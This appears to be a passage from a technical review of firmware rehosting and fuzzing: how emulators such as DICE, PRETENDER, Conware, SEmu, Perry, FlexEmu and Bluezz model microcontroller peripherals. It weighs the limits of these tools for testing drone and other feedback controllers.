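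Scharnowski and colleagues examined 61 distinct crashes from all their experiments. Forty-two were security bugs, ten of them in test programs that the researchers had made vulnerable on purpose. Another 16 occurred because the firmware did not check whether its own start-up had succeeded, and three were false alarms. This rate is low for a method that works without knowledge of the hardware, but it covers only crashes and does not measure the quality of a controller's commands.

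Finer models don't help much with those commands because both P2IM's search and Fuzzware's symbolic execution normally stop when the function that read the register returns. In a drone, this function belongs to the driver, so the analysis ends before the reading reaches the state estimator and the controller. The models therefore capture which values the driver can process, but not which rotation rates should follow from which motor commands.

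The fuzzer doesn't fill this gap for a neural network, because one pass covers almost all of the network's code. So the fuzzer is no more likely to keep a reading that produces a dangerous command than one that produces a harmless command.

### Sensor data that arrives through memory

In many devices, the DMA controller copies each converter result into an array in memory, and the control program reads that array instead of the converter's data register. If the emulator doesn't recognise the transfer, the program reads whatever the array contained before, often zeros. *DICE* (Mera, Feng and colleagues, 2020) found that 32 of one manufacturer's 34 families of 32-bit microcontrollers supported DMA. Of 350 compiled firmware images, 88 showed signs of using it, many of them for battery-powered devices such as drones.

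DICE, an addition to P2IM, detects DMA transfers without a model of the DMA controller. To set up a transfer, firmware normally writes two addresses, the source and the destination, into neighbouring registers. DICE checks for such a pair. If the firmware later reads from the memory at one of these addresses, DICE treats that memory as an input buffer and supplies fuzzer input for each read. The buffer's length isn't known in advance, so DICE extends the buffer as the firmware reads further into it. When the firmware sets up a new transfer on the same channel or writes to the buffer itself, DICE treats the memory as normal again.

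Mera and colleagues tested DICE on 83 sample programs. It found 33 of the 37 DMA input channels and did not mistake any other data for a transfer. It missed the other four because some DMA controllers need only a destination address, and DICE looks for a pair of addresses. They then fuzzed seven larger firmware images for 48 hours each and found five new bugs, three in industrial communication software and two in a music synthesiser. All five also occurred on the real devices. P2IM alone could not have found them, because the faulty code ran only after a command had arrived by DMA.

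Faster delivery of sensor data can also shorten a test. One of the seven images controls a soldering station's temperature with a PID loop and samples several converter channels by DMA. With DICE, its runs ended sooner and covered slightly less code because the readings used up the fuzzer's input faster. A drone would have the same problem. Fuzzware's starting inputs are 512 bytes long. If a gyroscope driver uses 14 bytes per sample and takes a thousand samples a second, that is enough for about 37 milliseconds of flight. The fuzzer can lengthen its inputs, but slow drift or a growing oscillation may take seconds to appear.

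DICE does not handle DMA transfers from memory to a peripheral because they don't directly affect the firmware's execution. Motor commands sent by DMA therefore have no effect in the emulator, like the commands that P2IM discards.

More recent systems improve individual parts of this approach. GDMA (2025) and *DyMA-Fuzz* automate DMA handling, and AidFuzzer (2025) adapts interrupts to the firmware's current state. *Stop Starving or Stuffing Me* (2026) deals with delivering the fuzzer's input when the firmware needs it. Reactive peripheral modelling (Wang, Hofhammer and colleagues, 2026) is meant for peripherals whose behaviour depends on timing or on other peripherals. *FirmReBugger* (2026) provides a common benchmark for firmware fuzzers.

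### Running the firmware at close to full speed

P2IM ran the drone's firmware on about 17 inputs a second. The emulator causes much of the delay because it translates the firmware's instructions into those of the host computer and redirects every memory access. *Forming Faster Firmware Fuzzers* (Seidel, Maier and Muench, 2023) presents SAFIREFUZZ, a system that avoids most of this work. It runs the firmware on a powerful ARM processor that executes nearly the same instructions as the microcontroller, and rewrites only the instructions that depend on where the code is stored. It replaces the library functions that access hardware with handwritten versions, instead of modelling registers. The drone's firmware needed 32 of these replacements.

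SAFIREFUZZ tested the drone's firmware on 7,280 inputs a second, compared with 9.7 for Fuzzware, which ran on a different type of server. But SAFIREFUZZ reached only 237 basic blocks, while Fuzzware reached 583. The drone was an exception, since the faster system also covered more code on most of the 12 firmware images that Seidel and colleagues tried. Part of the difference in coverage arises because the original code of the replaced functions no longer runs, but Fuzzware still reached 500 blocks when Seidel and colleagues excluded those functions.

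*Khost* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines fast execution with automatic register models. It uses KVM, a part of Linux that lets a virtual machine run its instructions directly on the host's processor. The host needs an ARM processor that can still run 32-bit code, such as the one in a Raspberry Pi 4. Khost adds software for the microcontroller features that this processor lacks, including the microcontroller's interrupt controller. The firmware keeps its own drivers, and Fuzzware's models supply the register values.

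On a standard set of computing tasks, Khost needed 90% to 95.5% less time than QEMU on the same server. One task, a small neural network, took 7.3 seconds in Khost and 119.6 in QEMU. It took 6.3 seconds when run directly on the server, so Khost's emulation added only one second. This is promising for learned controllers, which spend most of their time on similar arithmetic. Khost was up to 13% slower than QEMU at handling exceptions, such as system calls.

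Three teams have now fuzzed P2IM's drone and PLC firmware for 24 hours with Fuzzware, and their results differ widely:

| Experiment by | System | Drone: inputs per second | Drone: blocks reached | PLC: blocks reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnowski and colleagues | P2IM | not given | 1,270 | 507 |
| Scharnowski and colleagues | Fuzzware | not given | 1,836 | 603 |
| Seidel and colleagues | Fuzzware | 9.7 | 583 | 87 |
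| Seidel and colleagues | SAFIREFUZZ | 7,280 | 237 | 202 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Fuzzware | 17.1 | 582 | 633 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | SAFIREFUZZ | 2,910 | 239 | 143 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Khost | 231.5 | 1,436 | 744 |

Khost reached more than twice as many code blocks in the drone's firmware as Fuzzware did in the same experiment, but fewer than Fuzzware had reached in its developers' own tests. The two teams used different computers, settings and starting inputs, any of which could explain the difference between Fuzzware's results. Coverage figures are therefore hard to compare between papers, even when the firmware and the tool are the same.

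In Khost's fuzzing tests on 12 firmware images, Wang, Yang and colleagues found 16 distinct crashes and confirmed ten real bugs, five of them new. None was in the drone's firmware. Khost is designed to raise interrupts more sensibly than its predecessors, skipping those whose handler is just an endless loop and raising one when the firmware sleeps to wait for an event. Even so, some interrupts arrived before the firmware was ready for them, which caused false alarms in four images, including the PLC's. Inaccuracies in the register models that Khost takes from Fuzzware caused other false alarms in the heat press and a communication program.

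## How are peripheral models learned from recordings of real hardware?

Models inferred from firmware code return values that the driver will accept, but these can be very different from the values the hardware would return. A recording of real hardware contains actual sensor readings in the order they arrived. In 2015, Koscher and colleagues suggested learning approximate hardware models, and in 2019 Gustafson and colleagues published PRETENDER, which learns them from recordings. A tester needs the physical chip only while making the recording, and can then run the firmware on many emulators at once.

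Replaying the recording unchanged would work only if the firmware repeated the same accesses in the same order. Gustafson (2020), in *Discovery and Remediation of Vulnerabilities in Monolithic IoT Firmware*, notes that such replay is faithful only on the recorded program paths, which a fuzzer is meant to leave. PRETENDER therefore looks for simple rules that explain the recorded values and falls back on the recording only where it finds none.

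### Recording registers and interrupts

During recording, the firmware runs in an emulator on a PC. As in Avatar, the emulator forwards each register access to the real chip over a debugging link. PRETENDER logs the address, the value and whether the access was a read or a write. It has to record the accesses as they are forwarded because traffic between a processor and its on-chip peripherals never leaves the chip, and few production chips can output a record of it.

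Interrupts are harder to record. The chip can't raise them while the debugger has halted it, but if it runs freely, one interrupt may arrive while the emulator is still handling another. PRETENDER keeps the real processor in an endless loop and replaces its interrupt handlers with a short piece of code that reports the interrupt's number. The emulator then runs the firmware's own handler while the real processor waits inside the interrupt. When the handler finishes, both return to the code they were running before the interrupt.

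Two sources of interrupts can still conflict. In a program that read a temperature sensor, both the system timer and the sensor's bus raised interrupts. Gustafson and colleagues first recorded the timer and built a model of it, then used that model in place of the real timer while they recorded the bus.

### Finding the peripherals in the log

The recording is one long list of register accesses that doesn't show which registers belong to the same peripheral. A peripheral's registers usually have neighbouring addresses, with wide gaps between peripherals, so PRETENDER groups the addresses with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, and starts a new group after any gap of more than 256 bytes.

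An interrupt handler normally communicates with the peripheral that raised the interrupt, so PRETENDER assigns each interrupt to the peripheral whose registers the handler accessed most. It then looks for the register that enables the interrupt. Drivers usually enable interrupts as the last step of configuring a peripheral, so PRETENDER finds the last write to that peripheral before the first interrupt and assumes that the register written to is the one that enables it.

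Often only some of the register's bits enable the interrupt. Suppose the firmware writes 1011 and later 0011, and interrupts keep arriving after both writes. The two left-hand bits can't be needed to enable the interrupt, because each was zero at some point while interrupts were arriving. That leaves the two right-hand bits, so in emulation PRETENDER raises the interrupt for as long as both are set.

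The recording doesn't reliably show whether an interrupt occurs once per event or repeats until the firmware clears it. PRETENDER replays the recorded time gaps between interrupts. These gaps include any delay added by the debugging link, which would matter for a flight controller if the interrupt starts each control cycle.

### Four simple register models

PRETENDER next tries to fit one of four models to each register:

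| Model | Behaviour in the recording | What a read returns in emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Every read matches the last write | The last value written |
| Pattern | The values repeat, such as 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, or never change | The next value in the pattern |
| Increasing | At least the second half of the readings keeps rising | A value on a fitted line |
| Write-only | The firmware writes to the register but never reads it | Nothing was recorded to return |

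The increasing model is mainly for timers. Firmware often resets a timer or changes its speed during start-up, so the first readings are unreliable for estimating its later rate. PRETENDER fits a line to the readings by linear regression, removes those that fit badly and repeats this until the line matches the steady rate. In emulation, it returns the early readings as recorded and then generates values from the line indefinitely. A program that waits for the timer to reach a certain value can therefore keep running long after the recording ends.

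### A pointer that moves through the recording

Registers that fit none of these models tend to carry data or flags from outside the chip, such as a gyroscope's readings. For these registers, PRETENDER uses what Gustafson and colleagues call state approximation. It keeps the recorded sequence of reads, writes and interrupts for the whole peripheral, along with a pointer to the entry that seems to match the peripheral's current state.

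When the firmware reads a register, PRETENDER searches forward from its pointer in the recording for the next read of that register. If it finds one before the next write or interrupt, it returns the recorded value and moves the pointer there. Otherwise, it returns the register's most recent value and does not move the pointer. When the firmware writes a value, PRETENDER searches forward for the same write, then backward, and moves the pointer to the match. If the recording does not contain that write, the pointer stays where it is. Interrupts move the pointer in the same way as writes.

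Suppose a much simplified gyroscope interface has a single register. The firmware writes R to request the roll rate or P to request the pitch rate, then reads the answer in degrees per second. The recording has seven entries: (1) write R, (2) read 40, (3) read 42, (4) write P, (5) read −3, (6) write R, (7) read 15. In the emulator, the firmware makes its requests in a different order:

| Firmware's access | Pointer | Value returned |
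|---|---|---|
| Write R | Moves to entry 1 | |
| Read | Moves to entry 2 | 40 |
| Read | Moves to entry 3 | 42 |
| Read | Stays at entry 3, because entry 4 is a write | 42 |
| Write R | Moves ahead to entry 6 | |
| Read | Moves to entry 7 | 15 |
| Write P | Moves back to entry 4 | |
| Read | Moves to entry 5 | −3 |
| Write Y, for the yaw rate | Stays at entry 5, because the recording has no such write | |
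| Read | Stays at entry 5, because entry 6 is a write | −3 |

The firmware skipped one request and repeated another, but every response except the last matched its request. The last request was for the yaw rate, and the firmware received an old pitch rate with no sign of an error.

The roll rate also dropped from 42 to 15 regardless of what the motors were doing. Motor commands go to a timer, a separate peripheral with its own model, so they can't move the pointer in the gyroscope's recording.

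### Six programs on three boards

Gustafson and colleagues tested PRETENDER with six small programs on three development boards. Four programs came from the examples in mbed, ARM's development kit. The other two imitated commercial products, a thermostat and a door lock with a radio. The measure was the number of code blocks that each program executed. On one of the boards, the Nucleo L152RE, the results were:

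| Program | During recording | With all-zero replies | With PRETENDER's models | With random input added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking light | 218 | 86 | 218 | not tested |
| Light switched over a serial port | 545 | 85 | 545 | 636 |
| Temperature sensor reader | 1,185 | 61 | 1,185 | not tested |
| Button | 344 | 68 | 314 | not tested |
| Thermostat | 1,263 | 62 | 1,261 | 1,276 |
| Door lock | 665 | 87 | 665 | 758 |

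In 15 of the 18 pairings of a program with one of the three boards, the program executed exactly as many blocks with the models as during the recording. In two others the counts differed by at most two blocks, and the button program on the Nucleo L152RE executed 30 fewer. The counts are approximate because the emulator splits blocks where an interrupt arrives. Equal totals don't guarantee that the same blocks ran, but Gustafson and colleagues also checked by hand that each program behaved broadly as it had with its hardware.

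The last column of the table covers the three programs that respond to incoming data. The tester must choose where new input enters, the only manual step in the method. Here it entered through the serial port, and the other peripherals kept their models. Random input reached new code in all three programs on every board. It also triggered memory errors that the researchers had planted in the serial-port program and the door lock.

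### A thermostat that cannot cool the room

The thermostat is the closest of the six programs to a feedback controller. It reads a temperature sensor and switches on an output pin for an air conditioner when the temperature is too far from a preset value. It executed only 62 blocks when the replies were all zeros, but came within two blocks of the recorded run with PRETENDER's models.

Gustafson and colleagues took these models from a recording of the simpler program, which only reads the sensor. They recorded the thermostat only to get a block count for comparison. This is good evidence that models learned from one program can work with another on the same hardware, but it doesn't show whether the thermostat controls the temperature.

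Suppose the recorded room was at 26 °C and the thermostat is set to 21 °C. The program switches the cooling on, but the next reading also comes from the recording, so it is still about 26 °C. When the recording ends, the last reading repeats. In a real room, the temperature would fall, and the program would have to switch the cooling off at the right moment.

A better recording would not make the readings respond to the thermostat. The air conditioner was hypothetical, so the real board's output pin had no effect on the room. If Gustafson and colleagues had connected a real air conditioner, the recording would have included a falling temperature, but the model would have replayed that fall whether or not the emulated thermostat had switched the cooling on.

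Gustafson and colleagues aimed for survivable execution, which requires the firmware to keep running the same code as on the device and to be able to process inputs and follow paths that did not occur during the recording. Sensor readings don't have to be accurate or respond to the firmware's commands. A thermostat that receives 26 °C when the room is at 22 °C can therefore meet this standard, even though it won't control the temperature correctly.

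### What the recording leaves out

A model can reproduce only behaviour that the hardware showed during the recording. A timer model, for example, works for new firmware that configures the timer in the same way, but not for firmware that configures it very differently. The limit is even stricter for sensor data, because state approximation returns only values from the recording. If the recording came from calm flight, a neural controller would never receive the readings of a tumbling drone.

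Gustafson and colleagues list several kinds of hardware that PRETENDER can't model properly. It misses DMA transfers, which never appear in the log. It also fails with external storage chips, which have to return whatever the firmware last stored in them. This would affect tests of a drone that loads its neural network from a memory card, as PX4's RAPTOR does. Testers could not rely on a model recorded with one network on the card to supply a different one.

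PRETENDER models an external sensor and its on-chip bus interface as a single unit, so the tester has to make a new recording if the manufacturer changes the sensor or connects it to a different chip. Gustafson and colleagues consider separating the sensor from the interface an open problem, because the register log does not reliably show which values are the interface's own settings and which are data from the sensor.

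In their view, though, the main obstacle is getting a recording at all. PRETENDER needs access to the chip's memory, normally through a debugging port. Gustafson notes that manufacturers are advised to remove or disable these ports in finished products.

### Conware's reusable automata

Spensky, Machiry and colleagues, in *Conware* (2021), recorded each peripheral on a development board, instead of in the finished product, while the board ran the example code supplied with it. Their compiler adds a logging call to each access to a peripheral register and to the start of each interrupt handler. The program runs on the chip itself and stores the log in memory, which causes much less delay than recording over a debugging link. Five of the researchers had also worked on PRETENDER.

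When the log is full, the program stops and sends it to the PC, which a drone could not do in flight. The log held 2,000 entries in the tests. At one entry per byte, a gyroscope that sends 14 bytes a thousand times a second would fill it in about a seventh of a second.

Conware turns each peripheral's recording into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. It starts with a chain in which every write leads to a new state. Each state stores the values that the following reads returned, along with any interrupts that occurred. Conware then merges states that return the same values, provided that identical writes from them also lead to matching states. For a test program that printed "ON" and "off" over a serial port while it blinked a light, merging reduced the serial port's chain from 367 states to two. The resulting loops let the model keep running after the recording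 ends.

If several different values written to the same register all lead to the same state, Conware accepts any value there, so the serial port can print text that was not in the recording. If the current state has no rule matching a write, Conware searches the automaton for a state that does. A tester can also merge several recordings, export the model of a single peripheral, and move it to another chip by changing the addresses.

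Spensky and colleagues ran 11 example programs for ten minutes each, using peripheral models learned from each program's own recordings. Six programs reproduced the recorded order of register accesses exactly, if repeated reads count as one. The display program deviated most, with about 3% of the recorded entries missing.

A harder test used firmware that was not used to make the recordings. It controls a hobbyist's door lock that opens in response to a knock pattern, a code from a remote control or a coloured object. Spensky and colleagues merged the recordings of six example programs for the lock's parts and ran the firmware for an hour. It executed 362 of the 609 code blocks reachable from its main loop (59%) and 58 of the 68 functions (85%), and it printed the same text as on the real hardware. About 3% of its writes had no matching rule in the current state, so Conware had to search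 for one.

The lock is stronger evidence of reuse than the thermostat, because its models came from six separate programs. But the researchers had made sure the recordings contained inputs the lock would accept. The lock also involves little feedback, since turning its motor doesn't change the next knock.

Conware still depends on what the example code did. In one check, a program that did not use serial-port interrupts ran on a model recorded from a program that did. The first program printed one character and then waited forever, because the model kept returning a busy status for the port.

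Spensky and colleagues say PRETENDER replays its recordings mostly linearly, and they call Conware strictly more general. The first description is a little harsh, since PRETENDER's pointer can also move backward and the thermostat ran on another program's models. They used Conware's unmerged chains as a stand-in for PRETENDER in the comparison, so the results show that merging states helps, but not how much Conware improves on PRETENDER.

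Conware makes one simplification that matters for controllers: its models change state only when the firmware writes, although some hardware also changes state when the firmware reads. Spensky and colleagues could not detect such cases automatically.

Second, Conware raises timer interrupts at regular intervals, but not necessarily at the same intervals as the real hardware. Spensky and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to cause errors, because the firmware measures time by counting these interrupts. That is reasonable for a blinking light, but a simulated drone would move according to the simulator's clock. If a 1-millisecond timer interrupt came every 2 simulated milliseconds, the drone would rotate about twice as far between corrections as the controller was designed for.

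### Few successors, and little use of neural networks

Little work has followed. Li and colleagues surveyed 21 systems for emulating or testing firmware on ARM Cortex-M chips, and only PRETENDER and Conware used logs from real hardware. The researchers left both out of their large test because the firmware images they collected came without such logs.

Neural networks have played only a small part in learning peripheral models. In *Learning Device Models with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Clemens (2018) trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, on the inputs and outputs of six simulated devices, and left real hardware for later. The networks made no errors on four of the five simplest devices and got one of 131,072 outputs wrong on the fifth.

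The sixth device, a serial port, was much harder to model. Its network reached an average error of about 0.00002, but after more than 33,000 further rounds of training it still turned "Hello World!" into "Haxxo Wofxp!". Clemens suspects that the network learned the data output poorly because few of the random training commands sent data. Using a separate network for each type of output helped, and two of the three test settings then produced "Hello w/rld!". A network can therefore have a very low average error and still make mistakes in the few outputs that matter most.

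Schweitzer (2025) modeled peripherals from recordings of real hardware in *Modeling Embedded Peripherals with Neural Networks for Firmware Rehosting*, a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. The method handles each register separately, fitting a neural network or a formula found by automatic search, or else replaying the recorded sequence. Most registers needed only the replay. The models can also take as input the time since start-up and, for devices such as serial ports, the signals measured on the chip's pins.

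Schweitzer reports an average R² of 0.99 on six peripherals of one microcontroller. R² is the share of the variation in the recorded values that a model accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The models were good enough to run a password-hashing program, and a second test succeeded on one of the boards that PRETENDER had used. The method is still weak on interrupts and on memories whose contents depend on a long history.

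R² has the same drawback as Clemens's average error. If a register returned every value from 0 to 255 equally often and a model were always wrong by one, R² would still be above 0.999. An error of one hardly matters in a gyroscope reading, but it would make the driver reject the gyroscope's identity number.

None of these four projects tested a drone autopilot, a PLC or a learned controller. More recent systems mostly model the hardware from sources other than recordings. Wang and colleagues, for example, take their rules from chip reference manuals.

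## What is gained by building peripheral models from drivers, manuals and language models?

Chip manufacturers' reference manuals and published driver code describe far more of the hardware's behaviour than a recording can capture. A model built from these sources represents the chip itself, so it can be reused for any firmware written for that chip, whereas P2IM and Fuzzware infer a new model for each firmware image.

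### What the firmware leaves out

*What Your Firmware Tells You Is Not How You Should Emulate It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the PLC firmware from P2IM's tests to show why the firmware alone is not enough to model a peripheral. The PLC receives commands over a serial port, one byte at a time. Each byte raises an interrupt, and the main program acts only when more than seven bytes have arrived. The interrupt handler can receive a byte, send one or deal with an error, depending on the port's registers. None of these branches crashes, so an emulator that relies only on the firmware has no basis for choosing the receive branch. The emulator also raises the firmware's interrupts in rotation, so a complete command can take a very long time to arrive.

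An emulator that looks for register values to keep the firmware running can also hide bugs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of μEmu, which infers these values by symbolic execution, as Fuzzware does. If a memory error crashes the firmware, μEmu may treat the crash as a sign that it chose the wrong value and steer the firmware around faulty code that the real device would run.

### Turning a manual's sentences into rules

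Zhou and colleagues' system, SEmu, builds its peripheral models from the manual. An engineer first copies the relevant sections from the PDF, such as the register map and the description of each register's fields. A grammar parser, of the kind common before large language models, then finds sentences about registers and splits each one into a condition and an action.

For example, according to the manual of one NXP chip, a serial port sets a "data received" bit when its buffer holds at least a chosen number of words, and raises an interrupt if both this bit and an "interrupt enabled" bit are set. The emulator applies both rules when a byte arrives, so the interrupt handler runs when there is data to receive and reads the status bit as set.

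SEmu extracted 3,602 rules from five manuals, covering 26 kinds of peripheral. With these unedited rules, it failed all 66 of P2IM's sample tests because no firmware could finish setting up the chip's clock. On one chip, a register field shows which clock source is in use, but the manual describes the field only as set and cleared by hardware. SEmu turned this into a rule that returned a random value, so the firmware waited for a clock that never seemed to start. The correct rule copies the clock source selected by the firmware into the field.

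To find such errors, Zhou and colleagues ran 61 of the manufacturers' sample programs in the emulator. They knew the programs worked on real chips, so a stall or crash meant that a rule was wrong. Symbolic execution identified the register responsible, and a person checked its rules against the manual. They added 26 rules and changed or removed 21, after which SEmu passed all 66 tests. In a separate trial, three developers took two hours on average to repair the rules for one bus interface. The researchers estimate that an expert would need more than a week to write the same model from scratch.

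Another test compared SEmu with two real boards by recording the order in which each program's instructions ran. SEmu received a perfect score on the sample programs, while earlier tools scored between 73% and 86%. But the score covers only the path through the code, and it gives less weight to repeated steps. A controller could follow the right path with wrong sensor readings or at the wrong speed.

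In fuzzing tests on 16 firmware images, SEmu reported no false crashes or hangs. It reached 57.6% of the drone's code, compared with 46.7% for P2IM, but it reached less code than P2IM in some other images. One reason for the lower coverage is that SEmu raises interrupts that signal a hardware fault only when a fault has occurred. This is more realistic, but a tester has to simulate a sensor failure deliberately to see how a drone reacts to it.

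The rules can also expose mistakes in the firmware. To receive an interrupt, firmware has to enable it in both the peripheral and the processor's interrupt controller. The firmware of the self-balancing robot in P2IM's tests enabled one timer's interrupt in the timer but not in the interrupt controller, so that interrupt could never arrive.

### Working backwards from the driver

Driver code is more precise than a manual's prose, and it has to work with the real hardware. *A Friend's Eye is A Good Mirror* (Lei, Ling and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds models from the manufacturers' driver source code. If a serial-port driver always waits for a certain status bit before it reads the data register, the real port must set that bit when a byte arrives, or the driver would never work.

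The Perry system compiles the drivers and runs their functions by symbolic execution. It looks for the paths that end with a success code, records the register values that led there, and generates emulator code that produces those values at the right moments. This resembles Fuzzware's analysis, but Perry applies it to the manufacturer's whole driver library, including functions that a particular product never calls. Perry took about half an hour or less for 14 of 16 chips and chip families, and about nine hours for the slowest.

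Perry passed 49 of the 66 sample tests. The 17 failures came from six wrong or missing behaviours, and an error in one chip's clock unit caused nine of the failures. Six lines of code corrected all six behaviours. Perry also ran 20 of 29 further firmware images without changes, and the other nine after small corrections.

One of these firmware images was P2IM's drone. Lei and colleagues sent random bytes over the bus that normally carries its sensor readings, and watched the drone's status reports on the serial port. The firmware kept reading the data and running its position control. This is good evidence that sensor data can reach the control code through the real driver, but random readings can't show whether the drone would hold its position.

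A model inferred from a driver also inherits the driver's mistakes. One driver should have waited until an oscillator was ready, but it checked the bit that switches the oscillator on, which it had just set. Firmware with this driver would start normally on Perry's model, but on a real chip it might continue before the oscillator was stable. Lei and colleagues found the error by comparing the behaviour Perry had inferred with the manual. They found two driver bugs this way, and the manufacturers fixed both. A tester who wants to catch driver faults therefore needs a second source, such as the manual.

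### A language model fills in the blanks

Perry's rules suit simple peripherals such as serial ports but cover few others. *FlexEmu* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated what all peripherals of one kind share from what differs between chips. For example, most timers count up to a set value, then set a flag and may raise an interrupt. This behaviour is the same on chips from ST and NXP, but the registers have different names and positions.

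In FlexEmu, an engineer writes the behaviour shared by one kind of peripheral once, as a template with blanks for the registers. Each template combines up to nine kinds of building block, such as a register, a switch that turns a function on, or an event that can raise an interrupt. The researchers wrote templates for 12 kinds of peripheral, including timers, converters, serial ports, bus interfaces and DMA controllers. The templates averaged about 361 lines of code. Writing one takes roughly as much work as writing a model of a single peripheral by hand, but the template can be reused for many chips.

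A language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then reads the driver's source code and fills in the blanks. FlexEmu divides the job into seven steps, because longer requests produced worse answers. The language model first lists the chip's peripherals, then their registers, the fields in each register, and the fields that change when the firmware writes to others. Next, it matches the registers to the blanks in the template. The last two steps supply each peripheral's address and interrupt numbers.

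FlexEmu uses ordinary software to check the language model's answers. If the model gives the name of a constant instead of a number, FlexEmu finds the number in the driver code or compiles a small program to calculate it. It also rejects inconsistent answers and repeats the step, for example when two registers overlap or a field belongs to no known register.

Lei and colleagues tested FlexEmu on 90 firmware samples for 15 chips. Forty-six samples contained P2IM's 66 tests, and FlexEmu passed 65 of them. It also ran 42 of the other 44 samples correctly, including P2IM's drone, robot and PLC firmware. The remaining two needed an unusual register that none of the 12 templates covered.

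| System | Source of the models | Tests passed without corrections | Corrections needed to pass all 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEmu | Chip manuals | 0 | 16 rules |
| Perry | Driver code and symbolic execution | 49 | 6 lines of code |
| FlexEmu | Driver code and a language model | 65 | 1 line of code |

All three systems pass every test after corrections, so the table mainly shows how much repair work each one leaves.

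FlexEmu's one failure involved an analogue-to-digital converter. The language model left out a bit that the hardware should set, so the driver waited for it forever. The model's answer was incomplete but contradicted nothing, so it passed the checks. The researchers had generated each chip's emulator three times, and all three versions failed this test, so asking the model again and comparing its answers would probably not have revealed the error.

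They then fuzzed the Bluetooth software of three small operating systems and found ten new bugs. Fuzzware and a similar tool, Hoedur, found none of them in five 24-hour runs on each system, and often reported false crashes. One cause of the false crashes was that both tools raised interrupts that the firmware had switched off in the peripheral's own registers. The firmware had switched them off to protect data while changing it, so the unexpected interrupts corrupted the data.

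### Keeping interrupts, registers and DMA consistent

Reactive peripheral modelling, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, goes further in this direction. They make three criticisms of earlier models, using a Bluetooth radio as their example:

- **Separate choices.** Earlier emulators choose interrupts, register values and DMA data independently, although on a real chip all three follow from the same event.
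- **Lost order.** A radio reports the start of a packet and later its end, and the driver handles the end properly only if it has already seen the start. An emulator that supplies new data at every read can also mix parts of different packets.
- **Hidden links.** A timer can start the radio through a direct connection inside the chip. No instruction in the firmware starts the radio at that moment, so an analysis of the code can't show when it should start.

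Their models consist of rules with an event, a condition and an action. The action of one rule can be the event that triggers another. In simplified form, the rules for receiving a packet are:

| Event | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The timer reaches its set time | The firmware has connected the timer to the radio | Switch on the receiver |
| The receiver switches on | The radio was off | Warm up, then report "ready" |
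| A packet arrives | The radio is listening | Copy the packet into memory by DMA and report its start and end in order |
| The radio reports the start or end of a packet | The firmware has enabled that interrupt | Raise the interrupt |

So when the interrupt handler runs, the status registers match the event and the packet is already in memory. The fuzzer can't control interrupts or status values, and its data enters only as radio packets, as an attacker's would. SEmu's rules have a similar form, but Wang and colleagues say SEmu's current models do not capture the order of events or the links between peripherals.

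Writing the rules takes more manual work than FlexEmu's automatic extraction. Software generates the register layout from the manufacturer's machine-readable file, but a person has to read the manual and write the rules. The team needed about 12.5 hours to write 91 rules for nine peripherals on a Nordic chip, including 38 for the radio.

Wang and colleagues tested their system, Bluezz, on 18 firmware programs that use three different Bluetooth implementations, one of them closed-source. On average, it covered more than 2.6 times as many basic blocks as earlier tools. In the Bluetooth code alone, it covered 4.9 times as many as Fuzzware and 5.9 times as many as Hoedur. But Bluezz also had descriptions of realistic packets based on recorded radio traffic. Without these descriptions, its coverage soon stopped growing, so better peripheral models account for only part of the improvement.

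Bluezz found ten distinct crashes, and the researchers confirmed five new vulnerabilities from them. One was a double free, in which the program releases the same memory twice. The other four made the firmware fail an internal check. All five appeared only after two devices had connected, a stage the earlier tools rarely reached. Fuzzware and Hoedur together reported more than 3,000 crashes, but the researchers could trace none of them to the Bluetooth code.

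The benefit disappeared with simpler hardware. To adapt Bluezz to Grbl, open-source firmware that controls milling machines, the team spent about four hours writing 49 rules for seven peripherals on a different chip family. Bluezz, Fuzzware and Hoedur each covered more than 70% of the code and found the same two known bugs. Grbl mostly uses a serial port, timers and input/output pins, which the earlier tools handled well enough for fuzzing. The test did not check whether the machine would have moved its cutting tool correctly.

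Drone firmware may depend on more coordination between peripherals than Grbl does. If a timer triggers each gyroscope reading and DMA stores it, the reading must be in memory when the flight controller receives the interrupt. Reactive rules could represent that sequence, but Wang and colleagues did not test a drone.

### A hand-written drone model in Renode

Engineers still write many peripheral models by hand. A common tool is Renode, Antmicro's open-source framework for emulating processors, peripherals, sensors and networks of devices. It comes with more than 800 peripheral models. According to Renode's *Peripheral modeling guide*, an engineer writing a new model can attach a function to a register field, and the function runs whenever the firmware reads or writes that field.

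Bitcraze's *Successful emulation* describes a Renode model of the Crazyflie 2.1, the company's small quadcopter. Two students built the model for a master's thesis. They modelled only the microcontroller peripherals that the firmware uses, and added models of the drone's sensors. A tester can set the sensor readings by hand or load them from a file, pause the firmware at any line and change its memory. The students also simplified the link to the drone's second microcontroller, so the emulator doesn't model the radio or power management.

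The Crazyflie emulation has an advantage over the generated models because it includes sensor models. Perry and FlexEmu mainly reproduce the microcontroller's own peripherals, so a meaningful flight test with either would also need a model of the gyroscope.

The Crazyflie's automatic test, however, only starts the firmware and checks that the drone passes its self-test. Bitcraze explains that the project was meant to test firmware, not to make a simulated Crazyflie fly. Like PRETENDER's recordings, readings loaded from a file don't respond to the controller's commands.

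Manufacturers have begun to share some of the modelling work. Antmicro's *Simplifying Renode model generation with SystemRDL-to-C# conversion* (2025) presents a tool that generates a model's registers from a formal specification, but the engineer still has to write the peripheral's behaviour. Analog Devices' *How ADI Is Leveraging Renode to Accelerate Software Development for Embedded Intelligence* (2026) describes how the chip maker uses Renode to let customers test software before its chips are available.

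### Language models as authors

By late 2026, language models could do more than fill in templates. Lei and colleagues had thought it impractical to give FlexEmu's language model whole manuals, which can run to thousands of pages. A year later, Wang and colleagues had an agent extract a chip's behaviour from its documentation and propose the event-condition-action rules for a person to check. This cut the work on the Nordic chip's 91 rules from about 12.5 hours to about two. The researchers had already modelled that chip by hand, which probably made the checking easier, so an unfamiliar chip may take longer.

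Dingler (2026) used a language model to write a simulation of a car's electronic control unit and to repair the code in response to automatic test results. Dingler checked the simulated processor by comparing it instruction by instruction with a trusted simulator. Trusted simulators usually exist for processors but are often unavailable for peripherals.

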